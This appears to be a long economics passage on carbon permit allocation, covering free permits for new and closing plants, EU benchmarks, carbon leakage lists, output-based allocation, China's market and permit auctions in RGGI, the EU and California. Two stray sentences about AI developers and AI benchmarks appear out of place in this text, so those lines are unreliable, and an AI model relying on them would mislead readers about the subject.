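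Pahle, Fan and Schill (2011), in *How Emission Certificate Allocations Distort Fossil Investments*, put Germany's actual allocation rules into a numerical model of its electricity sector, where companies were building many coal plants at the time. Their results suggest that when the EU ETS began, investors could expect the windfall from free permits to cover more than half the capital cost of a new hard coal plant. Giving out free permits for fewer years would not have made investors prefer gas, because coal already had a cost advantage. Auctioning all the permits, or using the same benchmark for both fuels, would have made gas the main choice.

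The model estimates incentives, so it does not show how many of the coal plants companies would have built anyway. Its estimates also depend on what investors believed about future free permits. Germany's first plan promised new plants free permits for 14 years, but the EU stopped giving them to most power stations in 2013. A company that ordered a coal plant in 2006 and opened it in 2012 would have received free permits for only a year, after it had already paid for a plant that could run for decades.

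### Why old plants stay open

Taking permits away from closed plants also distorts companies' decisions. Suppose an old coal plant generates 1 million MWh a year and emits 1 million tonnes of CO2, for which it gets 1 million free permits. It sells its electricity for €48 million and spends €35 million on fuel, wages and upkeep. The permits it uses are worth €20 million, so the electricity costs €7 million more to produce than it sells for, and closing the plant would be efficient.

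If the owner can keep the permits after closing, it will close the plant, because selling them earns €20 million and running the plant earns €13 million. If it would lose the permits by closing, it will keep the plant open.

The effect can be stronger for a plant in decline. Suppose that some years later the plant generates only 500,000 MWh a year, at a cost of €55 per MWh before permits. It loses €3.5 million a year on its electricity and would close if there were no cap. But it still gets permits for its old output, needs only half of them and sells the rest for €10 million, so the rule keeps it open.

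Governments can also require a minimum level of production, which stops owners from keeping a plant open in name only. From 2013 to 2020, EU factories lost half their free permits if output fell to half the baseline or less, three-quarters if it fell to a quarter, and all of them if it fell to a tenth. For example, a cement plant with a baseline of 1 million tonnes might get 700,000 permits worth €20 each. If it made 490,000 tonnes, it would lose permits worth €7 million, but if it made 510,000, it would lose nothing. Each of the extra 20,000 tonnes would be worth €350 in permits, several times the price of cement. A company with falling sales therefore had reason to keep each of its plants just above half of its baseline instead of closing one and running the others at full capacity. Since 2021 the EU has made smaller and more frequent adjustments, which largely remove this jump.

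### Evidence that owners waited

If closure rules delay closures, more plants should close near the end of a phase, when their owners have collected nearly all the free permits due to them. Verde, Graf and Jong (2019), in *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS*, found this pattern in data for 2005–2013, with closures concentrated in 2007 and 2012, the last years of the first two phases. They then estimated each open plant's probability of closing in a given year, controlling for the characteristics of the plant, its owner and the economy, and concluded that closure rules had most likely delayed closures, especially in the second phase. An earlier version, Verde, Graf and colleagues (2016), in *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS industrial sector*, found the same end-of-phase effect among industrial plants.

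The difference between the phases makes sense because owners had little reason to keep a plant open for the last first-phase permits once the price had collapsed, whereas they could still use second-phase permits in the third phase.

Simple counts of plants leaving the scheme are less reliable. *EU ETS Installation Entries and Exits* (Raude, Mazzarano and Borghesi, 2024) lists 316 exits in 2008 and 1,178 in 2013, compared with 158 to 270 in each year between. The paper probably dates an exit to the first year without activity, a year later than Verde and colleagues do. Some of the 2013 exits may be bookkeeping artifacts, because the EU merged its national registries into one that year, which created duplicate accounts. For 2021 the paper lists 910 exits, excluding the British plants that left because of Brexit, while governments reported only 199 closures.

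A plant can also leave the scheme without shutting. Of the 219 closures governments reported in 2022, 133 were plants that had reduced their capacity to below the scheme's threshold of 20 MW. Verde and colleagues tried to include only plants that had really cut capacity, so their study is better evidence than the raw counts. But the rules changed when the old permits ran out, and some owners may have closed plants in 2012 because they expected fewer free permits in the third phase. That would still mean free permits had kept those plants open, but not that the closure rule alone had.

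Delays like these raise the cost of meeting the cap. In a study of individual plants, Marchioro attributes a significant share of the emissions cuts in the EU ETS to plants that left the system. If owners keep such plants open to collect permits, other firms have to make the same cuts in more expensive ways.

### Moving permits from an old plant to a new one

Germany and some other states softened the closure rule by letting a company transfer a closed plant's permits to a new plant. In Germany, the new plant had to open within 18 months before or after the old one closed. If the old plant was larger, the company could typically transfer only the share of permits that matched the new plant's capacity. If the new plant was larger, it could also get permits from the reserve for the extra capacity.

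Suppose an 800 MW lignite plant gets 6 million permits a year, and its owner wants to replace it with a gas plant of the same size. As a new entrant, the gas plant would get 2.1 million permits. If the old plant's permits are transferred to it instead, it gets 6 million and can sell the 3.9 million it does not need, for €78 million a year at €20 each. A new coal plant would need 4.5 million permits, so the owner could sell only 1.5 million, for €30 million. The number of transferred permits does not depend on the new plant's fuel, so the owner pays the full carbon cost of choosing coal. But the transfer lasted only for the new plant's first four years. After that, the plant got permits according to its own needs, and coal regained its advantage.

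The transfer rule reduces but does not remove the incentive to keep the old plant open. An owner who replaces the lignite plant with a gas plant gives up only the 2.1 million permits that the gas plant would have received as an entrant, instead of losing all 6 million from the old plant. Ellerman shows that the same holds when different companies own the two plants, because the new plant's owner will pay only for permits beyond those it could get free from the reserve.

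The rule probably favoured established companies. A newcomer with no old plant to close would have to find an owner willing to make a contract, and share the gain with that owner.

### Who pays for the extra capacity

The cap still limits total emissions, however many plants the rules keep open or help to build. Electricity customers barely change their use from hour to hour in response to price, so extra plants mainly displace other plants. They also lower electricity prices in some hours and reduce payments to plants for being on standby. Ellerman found that the permit price falls if new gas plants replace old coal plants, and rises if free permits lead companies to build coal plants instead of wind farms.

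Factories that compete with foreign producers are different, because more capacity in Europe means more production there and less abroad. European firms then need more permits, which raises the price, so the other firms in the scheme have to pay more for their permits or cut more of their own emissions.

A higher permit price also raises the price of electricity. Sijm and colleagues argue that under a fixed cap this may cancel most of what customers gain from the extra power stations. If firms can use credits from projects elsewhere, as they could in the EU scheme until 2020, they can buy more credits and the permit price rises less. Electricity then stays cheaper, but emissions within the scheme are higher.

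Free permits for new power stations are hard to defend as climate policy, since European power stations have few foreign competitors. For steel or cement, the same rules can be a deliberate subsidy to keep production in Europe. The government has to decide whether the production it keeps is worth the higher permit price for everyone else.

### Fairness and barriers to entry

The main argument for giving new entrants free permits is that established companies get them. The usual reply is that free permits compensate companies for investments they made before they knew about the cap, while a company that builds later can plan for the cap and build a cleaner plant or not build one. This reply is weaker when established companies receive far more than compensation, as most EU power companies did. But the government can correct that by giving them fewer permits, without adding a subsidy for new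 plants.

People may also find it unfair for a company to lay off its workers and keep receiving permits for a closed factory. Efficiency requires that the company continue to get them, but this is hard to defend politically, especially when the company moves production abroad.

A second concern is competition. Incumbents and entrants face the same marginal cost, so free permits do not give an incumbent a reason to undercut an entrant.

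But an entrant with no free permits has to raise the money to buy them. For an 800 MW gas plant, that is €42 million a year at €20 a permit, or €147 million at €70. An incumbent with enough free permits avoids this expense and can use the spare cash to survive a period of low prices. The need to raise money would not matter if every sound project could borrow at a fair rate, but new firms often have trouble borrowing. Lenders may charge them more or refuse them because they have no track record and no permits to offer as security.

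Under carbon trading, a new power plant can buy its permits from revenue, because it surrenders them months after customers have paid for the electricity. If it waits to buy, though, it risks a rise in the permit price. A new AI developer would have a harder time, because it has to use compute to train a model before it can sell anything.

Incumbents could also refuse to sell permits to a rival, or hoard them to raise the price. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, warns in *Marketable Permits* that allocating permits by historical use raises the risk of monopoly in the permit market and can reduce the incentive to innovate. It says auctions lower barriers to entry. An auction gives newcomers a regular supply of permits, whereas a reserve helps only those that apply before it runs out. Incumbents must also pay for their permits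 at auction.

It is hard to say how much any of this has discouraged entry in Europe. Verde and colleagues could identify closures in the EU's records but not new plants, because a new record may reflect only a rule change or a new account. The evidence that free permits distort investment and closures is therefore stronger than the evidence that entrants need them.

### The ten-year rule

Governments could not easily have dropped their rules for new entrants and closures at the same time. Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues (2005), in *The Ten-Year Rule*, noted that the Commission discouraged member states from allocating permits in ways that influenced how firms met the cap. Its guidelines barred governments from redistributing permits during a phase in response to firms' actions in that phase, yet the rules for new and closed plants had much the same effect. Åhman and colleagues proposed the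 ten-year rule to move gradually towards an allocation that gave more weight to efficiency.

A ten-year delay would weaken both incentives. If the owner of a closed plant kept its free permits for ten years, they would lose no permits by closing a plant with less than ten years left to run, and they could not collect permits forever. If new plants had to wait ten years for their first free permits, the subsidy would be worth less than half as much to an investor who discounts future income at 8% a year. The entrant would still have to buy permits for the first ten years, when a new firm is most likely to be short of cash.

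## Replacing past emissions with benchmarks

Grandfathering gives a dirty factory more free permits than a clean one that makes the same product. Since 2013, the EU has based industry's free permits mainly on how much a factory used to make and how much CO2 an efficient producer would emit in making it. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, describe the formula. A factory's yearly free permits for each product are:

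benchmark × historical activity × leakage factor × correction factor

For 2013–20, historical activity was the factory's median yearly output in 2005–08 or, if higher, in 2009–10. The leakage factor was 1 for industries that the EU thought might move production abroad. For the others, it started at 0.8 in 2013 and fell to 0.3 in 2020. When the claims add up to too many permits, the EU multiplies each claim by the correction factor to reduce it.

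### Two cement plants

Most of the CO2 from cement comes from making clinker, the baked material that companies grind into cement. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) gives the 2013 benchmark as 0.766 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. Suppose two plants each made 1 million tonnes of clinker a year in the baseline period and still do. Cement has a leakage factor of 1.

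| | Cleaner plant | Dirtier plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per tonne of clinker | 0.70 tonnes | 0.85 tonnes |
| Yearly emissions | 700,000 tonnes | 850,000 tonnes |
| Free permits in 2013 (correction factor 0.9427) | 722,000 | 722,000 |
| Permits to sell or buy in 2013 | sells 22,000 | buys 128,000 |
| Free permits in 2020 (correction factor 0.7801) | 598,000 | 598,000 |
| Permits to buy in 2020 | 102,000 | 252,000 |

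The cleaner plant is 150,000 permits a year better off, which is worth €3 million at €20 each. If the regulator had divided the same 1.44 million permits in 2013 in proportion to past emissions, the dirtier plant would have received 792,000 and the cleaner one 652,000. Neither plant loses free permits by cutting its emissions per tonne, so each can sell the permits it saves or buy fewer. The UK government's *Free Allocation Review* makes the same point about the British carbon market, which uses a similar formula.

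By 2020 the correction factor was so low that even a plant well below the benchmark had to buy permits. On average, it cut industry's free permits by nearly 14% over 2013–20. The EU did not need a cut in 2021–25, and López Hernández notes that the law now exempts the most efficient 10% of plants under each benchmark from any future cut. Industries with the lower leakage factor received far fewer free permits. If cement had been one of these industries, each plant would have received only 179,000 free permits in 2020.

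### How much of the past remains

The formula doesn't use a plant's past emissions, but it still rewards past output. If one plant made twice as much clinker as another in the baseline years, it gets twice as many permits. A firm that expects a new baseline can still gain by producing more in the years that will count toward it, but no longer by emitting more per tonne.

The choice of years still matters. The UK government lets firms leave out 2020, or both 2020 and 2021, when it calculates the historical activity used to set their permits for 2027–30. This presumably protects firms that lost business during the pandemic.

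Some products have no benchmark of their own. When the European Commission introduced the formula, it estimated that product benchmarks would cover about 75% of eligible emissions, a heat benchmark another 20%, and a fuel benchmark 5%. The EU multiplies the heat and fuel benchmarks by the amount of heat or fuel the plant used in the past, so a plant that wasted heat in the baseline years gets permits for the wasted heat too. The remaining 1% or less of emissions came from industrial processes rather than energy use, and the EU grandfathered these by giving plants permits for 97% of their own past emissions.

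### Setting and updating a benchmark

To set the first benchmarks, the EU's industry associations collected each plant's emissions and output for 2007–08, and independent verifiers checked the data. Suppose 40 plants make a product and the cleanest four, or 10%, emit 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.79 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product. The benchmark is their average, 0.74, so only two of the 40 plants get enough free permits to cover all their emissions.

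The Commission updated the benchmarks for 2021–25 using data from 2016 and 2017. The law required a cut of 0.2–1.6% for each year since 2008, or 3–24% over 15 years. The Commission cut 31 of the 54 benchmarks by the full 24%, which suggests that the best plants in many industries had improved at least as fast as the maximum rate. The yearly range is now 0.3–2.5%, and the values adopted in June 2026 reduce average free allocation by more than 16% compared with 2021.

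Updating benchmarks can penalize the best plants for improving. If only ten plants make a product, the best 10% is a single plant, and the benchmark is its own emissions rate. If that plant gets cleaner, it will receive fewer permits in the future, although so will its nine rivals. The penalty is smaller when there are more plants, and disappears if the benchmark is already falling at the maximum rate.

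The regulator must also decide what counts as the product. If it chose cement and gave permits for each tonne sold, companies could buy clinker from elsewhere and collect permits for emissions they never made. If it chooses clinker, as the EU did, they earn nothing by replacing some of the clinker in their cement with slag or ash. Branger and colleagues note that California counts clinker plus mineral additives to deal with both problems. (A similar question would arise for the benchmarks proposed for AI, whose output is harder to measure than cement.)

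In *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), the European Court of Auditors found other weaknesses. Some plants could shift emissions to power stations by using more electricity and still keep their free permits. Factories that burn wood or other biomass typically received more permits than they needed, because they do not have to surrender any for those emissions. The auditors still thought benchmarks gave firms a stronger incentive to cut emissions than grandfathering did.

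Since then the EU has added conditions to the formula. A plant can lose 20% of its free permits if it fails to carry out the energy-saving measures that an audit recommended. The same penalty applies to plants dirtier than 80% of the plants covered by the same benchmark, unless they have an approved plan for becoming climate neutral.

### Which industries might leave

The EU justifies giving free permits to industry mainly by the risk of carbon leakage, the movement of production and its emissions to countries without a carbon price. It keeps a list of industries at risk. To decide which belonged on the list for 2013–20, it used two measures:

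- **Carbon cost** was the cost of the industry's permits and of the carbon price in its electricity bills, as a share of its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms). The EU assumed a permit price of €30.
- **Trade intensity** was the industry's exports to and imports from outside the EU, divided by its total sales plus those imports.

An industry joined the list if its carbon cost was above 5% of value added and its trade intensity was above 10%, or if either was above 30%. Suppose an industry has €1 billion of value added, emits 1.5 million tonnes of CO2 and uses 1 million MWh of electricity. The EU counted 0.465 tonnes for each MWh, so at €30 a tonne the carbon cost is €59 million, or 5.9% of value added. If the industry sells €4 billion of goods, exports €250 million and competes with €350 million of imports, its trade intensity is 14% and it joins the list.

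An industry with hardly any emissions would also qualify if its trade intensity were 31%. Martin and colleagues found that most industries on the list had qualified because of trade, and that most of these had carbon costs below 5%. Firms outside the list produced only about 15% of manufacturing emissions in the study's sample. The assumed permit price also overstated carbon costs, since permits sold for less than €10 throughout 2013–17.

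The list for 2021–30 is shorter and still based on trade and emissions. The EU can also assess single products, such as concentrated tomato purée, which is on the list. Listed industries get free permits for 100% of their benchmark amount, except where the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is gradually replacing free permits. Other industries, such as lignite mining, get 30%, which the EU will phase out by 2030.

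The auditors found that the industries on the new list produced 94% of the EU's industrial emissions. That does not show the list is wrong, because a few industries with high carbon costs produce most of the emissions. The stronger criticism is that the EU gives every industry on the list the same protection. California and Québec instead classify industries as high, medium or low risk, and the auditors recommended a similar system for the EU. They also noted that the Commission had estimates of how much of the carbon cost each industry could pass on to customers, but did not use them in its test.

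### Evidence that industry has left

Before the EU ETS, economic models predicted that for every 100 tonnes that countries cut under the Kyoto Protocol, emissions elsewhere would rise by 5 to 35 tonnes. Studies of firms' actual behaviour have found much less of this leakage. The auditors cite a study for the Commission that found no evidence of it, and an OECD study in which companies in the EU ETS did better than comparable companies outside it. Martin and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,700 European companies in 2005–08 that found a small fall in employment but no significant effect on value added or profit margins. Another study found lower productivity and profits in the first phase, but no effect on employment.

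Industry can reply that firms stayed because they had free permits. These studies cannot rule that out, since nearly all permits were free until 2012 and prices were low for years afterwards. The studies would also miss some slow effects, such as a company keeping its old European steelworks running for decades while building every new one in Asia.

In early 2026, energy-intensive companies asked the EU to stop lowering the benchmarks, and several governments warned about adding to costs when energy was already expensive. The case for some protection is stronger at €70 a permit than at €7, but that does not mean every industry on the list needs the full amount.

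### How many permits it would take to keep firms

Martin and colleagues tried to estimate how much protection firms needed. In 2009, they interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries, 446 of them in the EU ETS. They asked how a carbon price would affect each site if the firm got no free permits, and if it got free permits for 80% of its emissions. Interviewers scored the answers from 1 (no harm) to 5 (complete closure) without telling the managers. A score of 3 meant losing at least 10% of production or jobs to other places. Firms in the EU ETS averaged 2.14, and there was no industry in which the average firm expected to close and move abroad.

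The researchers converted the scores into probabilities of leaving and calculated where free permits would do the most good. Suppose one firm has a 50% chance of leaving with or without free permits, while a second firm of the same size has a 10% chance without them and a 1% chance with them. The government should give its permits to the second firm, although the first is more likely to leave. Most of the managers said free permits would make no difference to their plans, so the best allocation gives their firms none.

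The EU's formula gave firms free permits for 52.3% of their emissions. Martin and colleagues estimated that free permits for 13.0%, given to the right firms, would have kept the risk of leakage the same, and 1.6% would have kept the risk to jobs the same. The margins of error are large, but their upper ends are only 22.3% and 7.0%. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated the excess compensation at about €6.7 billion a year.

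A government could not easily save that much, because it does not know which firms would stay anyway, and firms have good reason to hide it. When the researchers assumed that the government could choose only between whole industries, the best allocation of the same number of permits reduced the emissions at risk only from 22.8% to 21.9%. A simple formula using each firm's past emissions and number of employees reduced the jobs at risk from 6.9% to 4.6% but did not significantly reduce leakage. The EU's formula may therefore be close to the best practical way of preventing leakage with that many permits, but a poor way of protecting jobs.

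The estimates also depend on what managers expected in 2009 and on the probabilities the researchers assigned, such as a 55% chance of leaving for a score of 4. The less ambitious findings are more useful to a regulator. Carbon cost predicted the managers' scores well, but trade intensity did not. Martin and colleagues estimated that governments could raise about €3 billion a year by ending free permits for industries that trade a lot but emit little, without significantly increasing the risk.

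### Paying for output

A government that wants to keep production at home, as in the earlier steelmaker example, has to tie free permits to current output, but doing so weakens the incentive to use less of a polluting product.

Suppose a cement company emits 0.80 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, the benchmark is 0.766 and a permit costs €70. The company could replace a tonne of clinker with slag at an extra cost of €20. If its free permits are fixed, the switch saves €56 in permits, so the company makes it. If it instead gets 0.766 free permits per tonne of clinker, the switch also loses it €53.62 in free permits. It then saves only €2.38 in permits, so it keeps using clinker. The price of cement also hardly rises under the benchmark, so builders have little reason to use less of it or choose timber.

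The company still has an incentive to make each tonne more cleanly. If it emits 0.05 tonnes less for each tonne of clinker, it saves €3.50 under either rule. Tying permits to output therefore works fairly well when most of the cheap emissions cuts come from cleaner production, but badly when they come from using less of the product.

Branger and colleagues report that economists generally prefer selling all the permits and adding a charge on imports. Without such a charge, several studies have recommended tying free permits to output, because this keeps production from moving abroad.

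### Cement plants that chased a threshold

From 2013 to 2020, the EU tied permits to output only through the thresholds described in the previous section, at 50%, 25% and 10% of a plant's historical activity. A plant's output in 2012 determined its permits for 2013, and by then cement consumption in several countries had fallen to roughly half its 2007 level.

Branger and colleagues describe a plant with a historical activity of 1 million tonnes of clinker that would normally have made 400,000 tonnes in 2012. By making another 100,000 tonnes, it would reach the 50% threshold and keep the half of its permits that it would otherwise lose, worth €2.9 million at the then-expected price of €8 each. After covering the extra emissions with permits worth €640,000, it could lose up to about €22 on each extra tonne and still come out ahead.

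A study of 246 clinker plants used their emissions to infer how much each had made. It estimated from earlier data how much they would have made in 2012 without the thresholds. In countries where demand had collapsed, 50 plants should have lost permits according to these estimates, but only 20 did. Many plants had output just above 25% or 50% of their historical activity, a pattern absent in 2011.

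The thresholds led companies to make an extra 6.4 million tonnes of clinker, about 5% of EU output, and so emit an extra 5.8 million tonnes of CO2. Output in Spain was 28% higher than it would have been without the thresholds, and output in Greece was 56% higher. One Portuguese company appears to have raised output at one plant from 34% to 64% of historical activity while reducing it at its other two. Net clinker exports from the countries with low demand rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million, and went mainly to Africa and Latin America. Spanish companies also put more clinker in their cement, reversing an earlier reduction.

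The size of the effect is uncertain because the margin of error on the extra clinker runs from 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes, and the estimate assumes that the rules did not change cement consumption or prices. But cement executives admitted the practice in interviews, and it is otherwise hard to explain why so many plants ended up just above the thresholds.

The thresholds reduced the industry's free permits by only 4%. Branger and colleagues estimate that tying permits fully to output would have reduced them by 32%. Companies would then have had no reason to aim for a particular threshold, but they would also have had less reason to replace clinker with other materials.

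Under the 15% rule that replaced the thresholds in 2021, a plant that just crosses the line loses much less than half its permits, but each permit is now worth far more. Suppose a plant with a historical activity of 1 million tonnes is due 700,000 free permits. It keeps them all if its average output is 860,000 tonnes, but at 840,000 tonnes it loses 112,000 permits, worth €7.8 million at €70 each. That is more than the half-allocation in the 2012 example was worth. The Commission has adopted rules against manipulation, but a plant close to the line still has a strong reason to produce a little more.

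### China's market without a fixed cap

China's national carbon market, the world's largest by emissions covered, bases free permits on output and has no fixed cap on the total. According to S&P Global, the government sets how much a company can emit for free per unit of product, such as a megawatt-hour of coal-fired electricity or a ton of crude steel.

Suppose the benchmark for coal-fired electricity is 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. A coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes has to buy 0.1 permits for each MWh, and one that emits 0.7 tonnes has 0.1 to sell. The dirtier plant has a reason to become more efficient or run less, but the cleaner one earns more by burning more coal. If every plant generates 10% more electricity, the number of permits also rises by 10%. A wind farm gets no permits under this benchmark, whereas the EU's principle is to use the same benchmark for a product however a plant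 makes it.

Emissions covered by the market rose from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024. They might have grown faster without the market, so the rise does not prove that it failed. But its rules allow emissions to grow with output, so it cannot guarantee a national limit.

In August 2025, China's leadership published a plan to change this. According to ICAP, the market is to cover all major industrial emitters by 2027 and to have a cap by 2030, with some permits sold at auction. The government intends to cap emissions in some industries as early as 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China Unveils Key Upgrades for National Carbon Market* (2025).

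Once the cap is fixed, total output multiplied by the benchmark can exceed the permits available. If output grows by 10% and the cap does not, China will have to cut every firm's allocation by about 9%, lower its benchmarks, or base permits on past output. If it cuts allocations equally, each firm that expands will take some of its extra permits from the others.

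## Selling permits at auction

Benchmarks stop a regulator from rewarding past pollution, but officials still have to collect output data, set the benchmarks and guess which industries might move abroad. An auction spares them most of this work, because the permits go to the highest bidders.

### One auction with five bids

Suppose a government offers 100,000 permits and five firms each send in one sealed bid:

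| Firm | Price it offers | Permits it wants | Running total | Permits it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €80 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| B | €76 | 25,000 | 55,000 | 25,000 |
| C | €72 | 20,000 | 75,000 | 20,000 |
| D | €70 | 40,000 | 115,000 | 25,000 |
| E | €65 | 35,000 | 150,000 | 0 |

The auctioneer starts with the highest bid and works down until the permits run out, which happens partway through D's bid. Every winner pays D's price of €70 per permit, and the government earns €7 million. Economists call this a sealed-bid, uniform-price auction.

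If the government instead charged each winner its own bid, the same bids would bring in €7.49 million, but the firms would bid differently. Firm A would try to guess the lowest winning price and bid just above it, and a small firm without analysts would probably guess less accurately. When everyone pays the same price, a small firm can bid what a permit is worth to it, because its bid hardly affects what it pays.

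A large firm can still gain by asking for fewer permits than it wants. Suppose a permit is worth €70 to D, so it gains nothing by winning 25,000 at that price. If it asks for 24,000, the top four bids add up to 99,000, the last 1,000 permits go to E, and the price falls to €65. D gains €5 on each of its permits, or €120,000, and the government raises €500,000 less. To do this reliably, D would have to know roughly what the others were bidding, and sealed bids hide that.

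The main alternative is an ascending-clock auction. The auctioneer announces a low price, firms say how many permits they want, and the price rises until they want no more than the number on offer. If the five firms answered honestly, the clock would also stop at €70. Cramton and Kerr recommended this format for carbon because bidders learn from one another as the price rises, which helps most in a new market, where nobody is sure what a permit is worth. But if the auctioneer reveals total demand, D can also see when to ask for fewer permits, and once permits trade every day, firms can learn the price from those trades instead. The EU, California and the north-eastern US states all use sealed bids and a uniform price.

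### Three markets that sell permits

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) covers power stations in eleven US states from Maine to Virginia. It held its first auction in September 2008, before any power station needed a permit. At the second auction, permits sold for $3.38 each, according to Energy Risk's *RGGI allowances reach $3.38 clearing price*. Potomac Economics, which monitors the market for the states, reports in its *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025) that 94% of permits were first sold at auction. By the end of 2025, the states had sold 1.51 billion permits for $10.1 billion. The September 2026 auction was the first to raise more than $1 billion, as Courtin, Goodman and Brindle (2026) note in *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*, a post for an environmental group that supports the scheme.

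The EU began common auctions in 2013. Most member states now sell permits through a shared platform on the European Energy Exchange in Leipzig. Germany and Poland opted out of the shared platform, although Germany runs its national auctions on the same exchange.

California gives free permits to electricity and gas utilities but requires them to consign many of these permits, or hand them over for sale at the state's auctions. Investor-owned electric utilities must consign all of their permits, and gas suppliers must consign a share that rises each year. Publicly owned electric utilities may use theirs directly. The utilities must spend the proceeds for the benefit of their customers. The California Senate's *Cap-and-trade* (2025), a briefing for legislators, gives the 2024 split as 46% of permits for the state to sell, 37% for the utilities, 14% free to industry and 3% for a reserve against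 price spikes.

| | RGGI | EU ETS | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Quarterly | Daily | Quarterly |
| Share sold at auction | 94% of permits so far | Up to 57% of the cap | 46% by the state, up to 37% by utilities |
| Recent price | $37.65 (September 2026) | €73.43 (2025 average) | $32.88 (November 2026) |

Each RGGI permit covers a short ton (about 907 kilograms), so its price per metric tonne is about 10% higher than the table shows. The California price comes from KALW's *California's 'cap-and-invest' revenues may not help state meet transit, housing needs* (2026).

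Under consignment, a utility sells its free permits at auction and then buys permits for its own emissions, so that it can charge customers for the cost of permits and return the auction money to them separately. Suppose permits add one cent to the price of each kilowatt-hour (kWh), and the utility divides its auction money equally, giving each household $80 a year. A household that uses 4,000 kWh pays $40 more for electricity and comes out $40 ahead. One that uses 12,000 kWh pays $120 more and loses $40. Both save an extra cent for every kWh they do not use. If the utility used its free permits to keep the price down instead, heavy users would get most of the benefit and nobody would have a new reason to save electricity.

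### Rules for buyers

If a government sells permits daily, a firm can buy them as it needs them and no single sale matters much. With quarterly sales, each auction is larger and attracts more attention, but a firm that misses one has to wait three months or buy from other holders.

RGGI lets anyone bid who meets its registration and payment rules, including banks and investment funds. According to RGGI, Inc.'s *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026), no bidder may bid for more than 25% of the permits on offer, which was about 6.8 million permits in the September 2026 auction. Firms that share an owner or have agreed to bid together count as one bidder and must declare such ties in advance. Four unconnected firms could still have bought all the permits, so the rule would give much less protection in a market with only a few buyers. California also limits how many permits a firm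 can hold, with some exemptions for permits it needs to cover its emissions.

### Price floors, price ceilings and unsold permits

A reserve price is the minimum at which the government will sell permits. RGGI's was $2.00 in 2014 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching $2.69 in 2026, far below current prices. But in June 2012, when power stations had many more permits than they needed, RGGI sold only 57% of the permits on offer, all at that year's minimum of $1.93.

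A government that offers unsold permits again at the very next auction may push the price down again. California waits until two auctions in a row have cleared above its minimum price and then releases the unsold permits gradually. Any that remain unsold after 24 months go into reserves that the state opens only when prices are high. California has moved 37 million permits this way, according to ICAP. The EU publishes no minimum price. Its exchange cancels an auction if the bids do not cover all the permits or the price is well below the market price, and adds the permits to later auctions.

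RGGI also adjusts the number of permits when prices are low or high. If an auction in 2026 would clear below $8.41, most of the states permanently withhold some permits, though no auction has triggered this rule since it began in 2021. If an auction would clear above $18.22, the states add permits from a cost containment reserve until the price falls to that level or the reserve runs out. In March 2026 they added 7.85 million permits to an offering of 18.2 million, according to RGGI, Inc.'s *CO2 Allowances Sold for $24.99 in 71st RGGI Auction* (2026). This emptied the reserve for the year, and the price still reached $24.99. The next auction cleared at $35.00.

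The reserve weakens the cap because its permits are added to the yearly limit. From 2027 it will hold up to 23.5 million permits a year, even without Virginia's, compared with a cap of 69.8 million. The states will sell some of them once the price passes $19.50 and the rest once it passes $29.25. *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas* (Caiazza, 2026), by a critic who has followed RGGI since it began, reports that permits for future delivery cost more than $47 in mid-November 2026. At that price, the states may sell the whole reserve early in 2027. A government that wants a firm limit on the number of permits would have to accept higher prices or fill the reserve with permits taken from within the cap.

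### Whether auctions find the market price

If an auction works well, its price should be close to the price in the secondary market, where firms trade permits they already hold. In the EU the two averaged €64.74 and €65.23 in 2024, a gap of less than 1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the exchange cancels any auction that comes out far below the market. RGGI has no such rule, and its prices are still fairly close:

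| Year | Average auction price | Average futures price |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $13.46 | $13.41 |
| 2023 | $13.58 | $14.08 |
| 2024 | $20.17 | $21.57 |
| 2025 | $21.81 | $22.81 |

One average covers four auction days and the other covers a whole year of trading, so some of the gap between them comes from timing. In 2025, auction prices ranged from 6% below to 2% above the quarter's average futures price.

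The auction and market prices were much further apart in June 2026. Permits had been trading at around $45, according to *RGGI Market Update* (2026), a note from Xpansiv, a company that runs trading venues, but the auction cleared at $35. The market price then fell to $39.35 the same day, so a winning bidder could have immediately resold some permits for over $4 more than they paid. That difference comes to about $80 million across all 18.3 million permits, though the price would have fallen further if the winners had tried to sell them all.

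The higher price may have been the wrong one. The market had been unsettled since spring, when news that Virginia would rejoin early helped push prices from about $29 to $53 in three weeks. The average bid in June was only about $32, and the market monitor found no material evidence of collusion. The gap was small again in September, when the auction cleared at $37.65 and the market price a week later was $39.99, according to S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026).

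Small auctions can produce less stable prices. Massachusetts runs a separate market for its own power stations. In December 2025, its auction drew ten bidders and the price was $22.00 (Potomac Economics, 2025). In March 2026, the state offered the same number of permits, ten bidders again took part, and the price was $30.00. In June, it offered nearly three times as many, and the price was $20.07 (Potomac Economics, 2026). Although bidders wanted at least twice the number of permits on offer each time, a firm planning an investment would learn little from any one of these prices.

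### Whether large buyers win everything

Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 72* (2026) lists what each bidder won in June 2026, without naming them. Of the 55 bidders, 46 won permits. The largest winner took 1.835 million, or 10% of the total, and the top five took 37%. The smallest winner bought 15,000 for $525,000. The report gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of each bidder's percentage share, of 523. That is low by the usual standards and about what 19 bidders of equal size would produce.

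Potomac Economics, which works for the states that run the auctions, found no sign that the rules had kept anyone out, though its data cannot show how many small firms never applied. Any firm that did not want to bid could still buy permits from other traders. Companies that mainly buy permits to cover their own emissions ended 2025 holding 51 million permits acquired that year from other traders and 37 million from auctions and state allocations.

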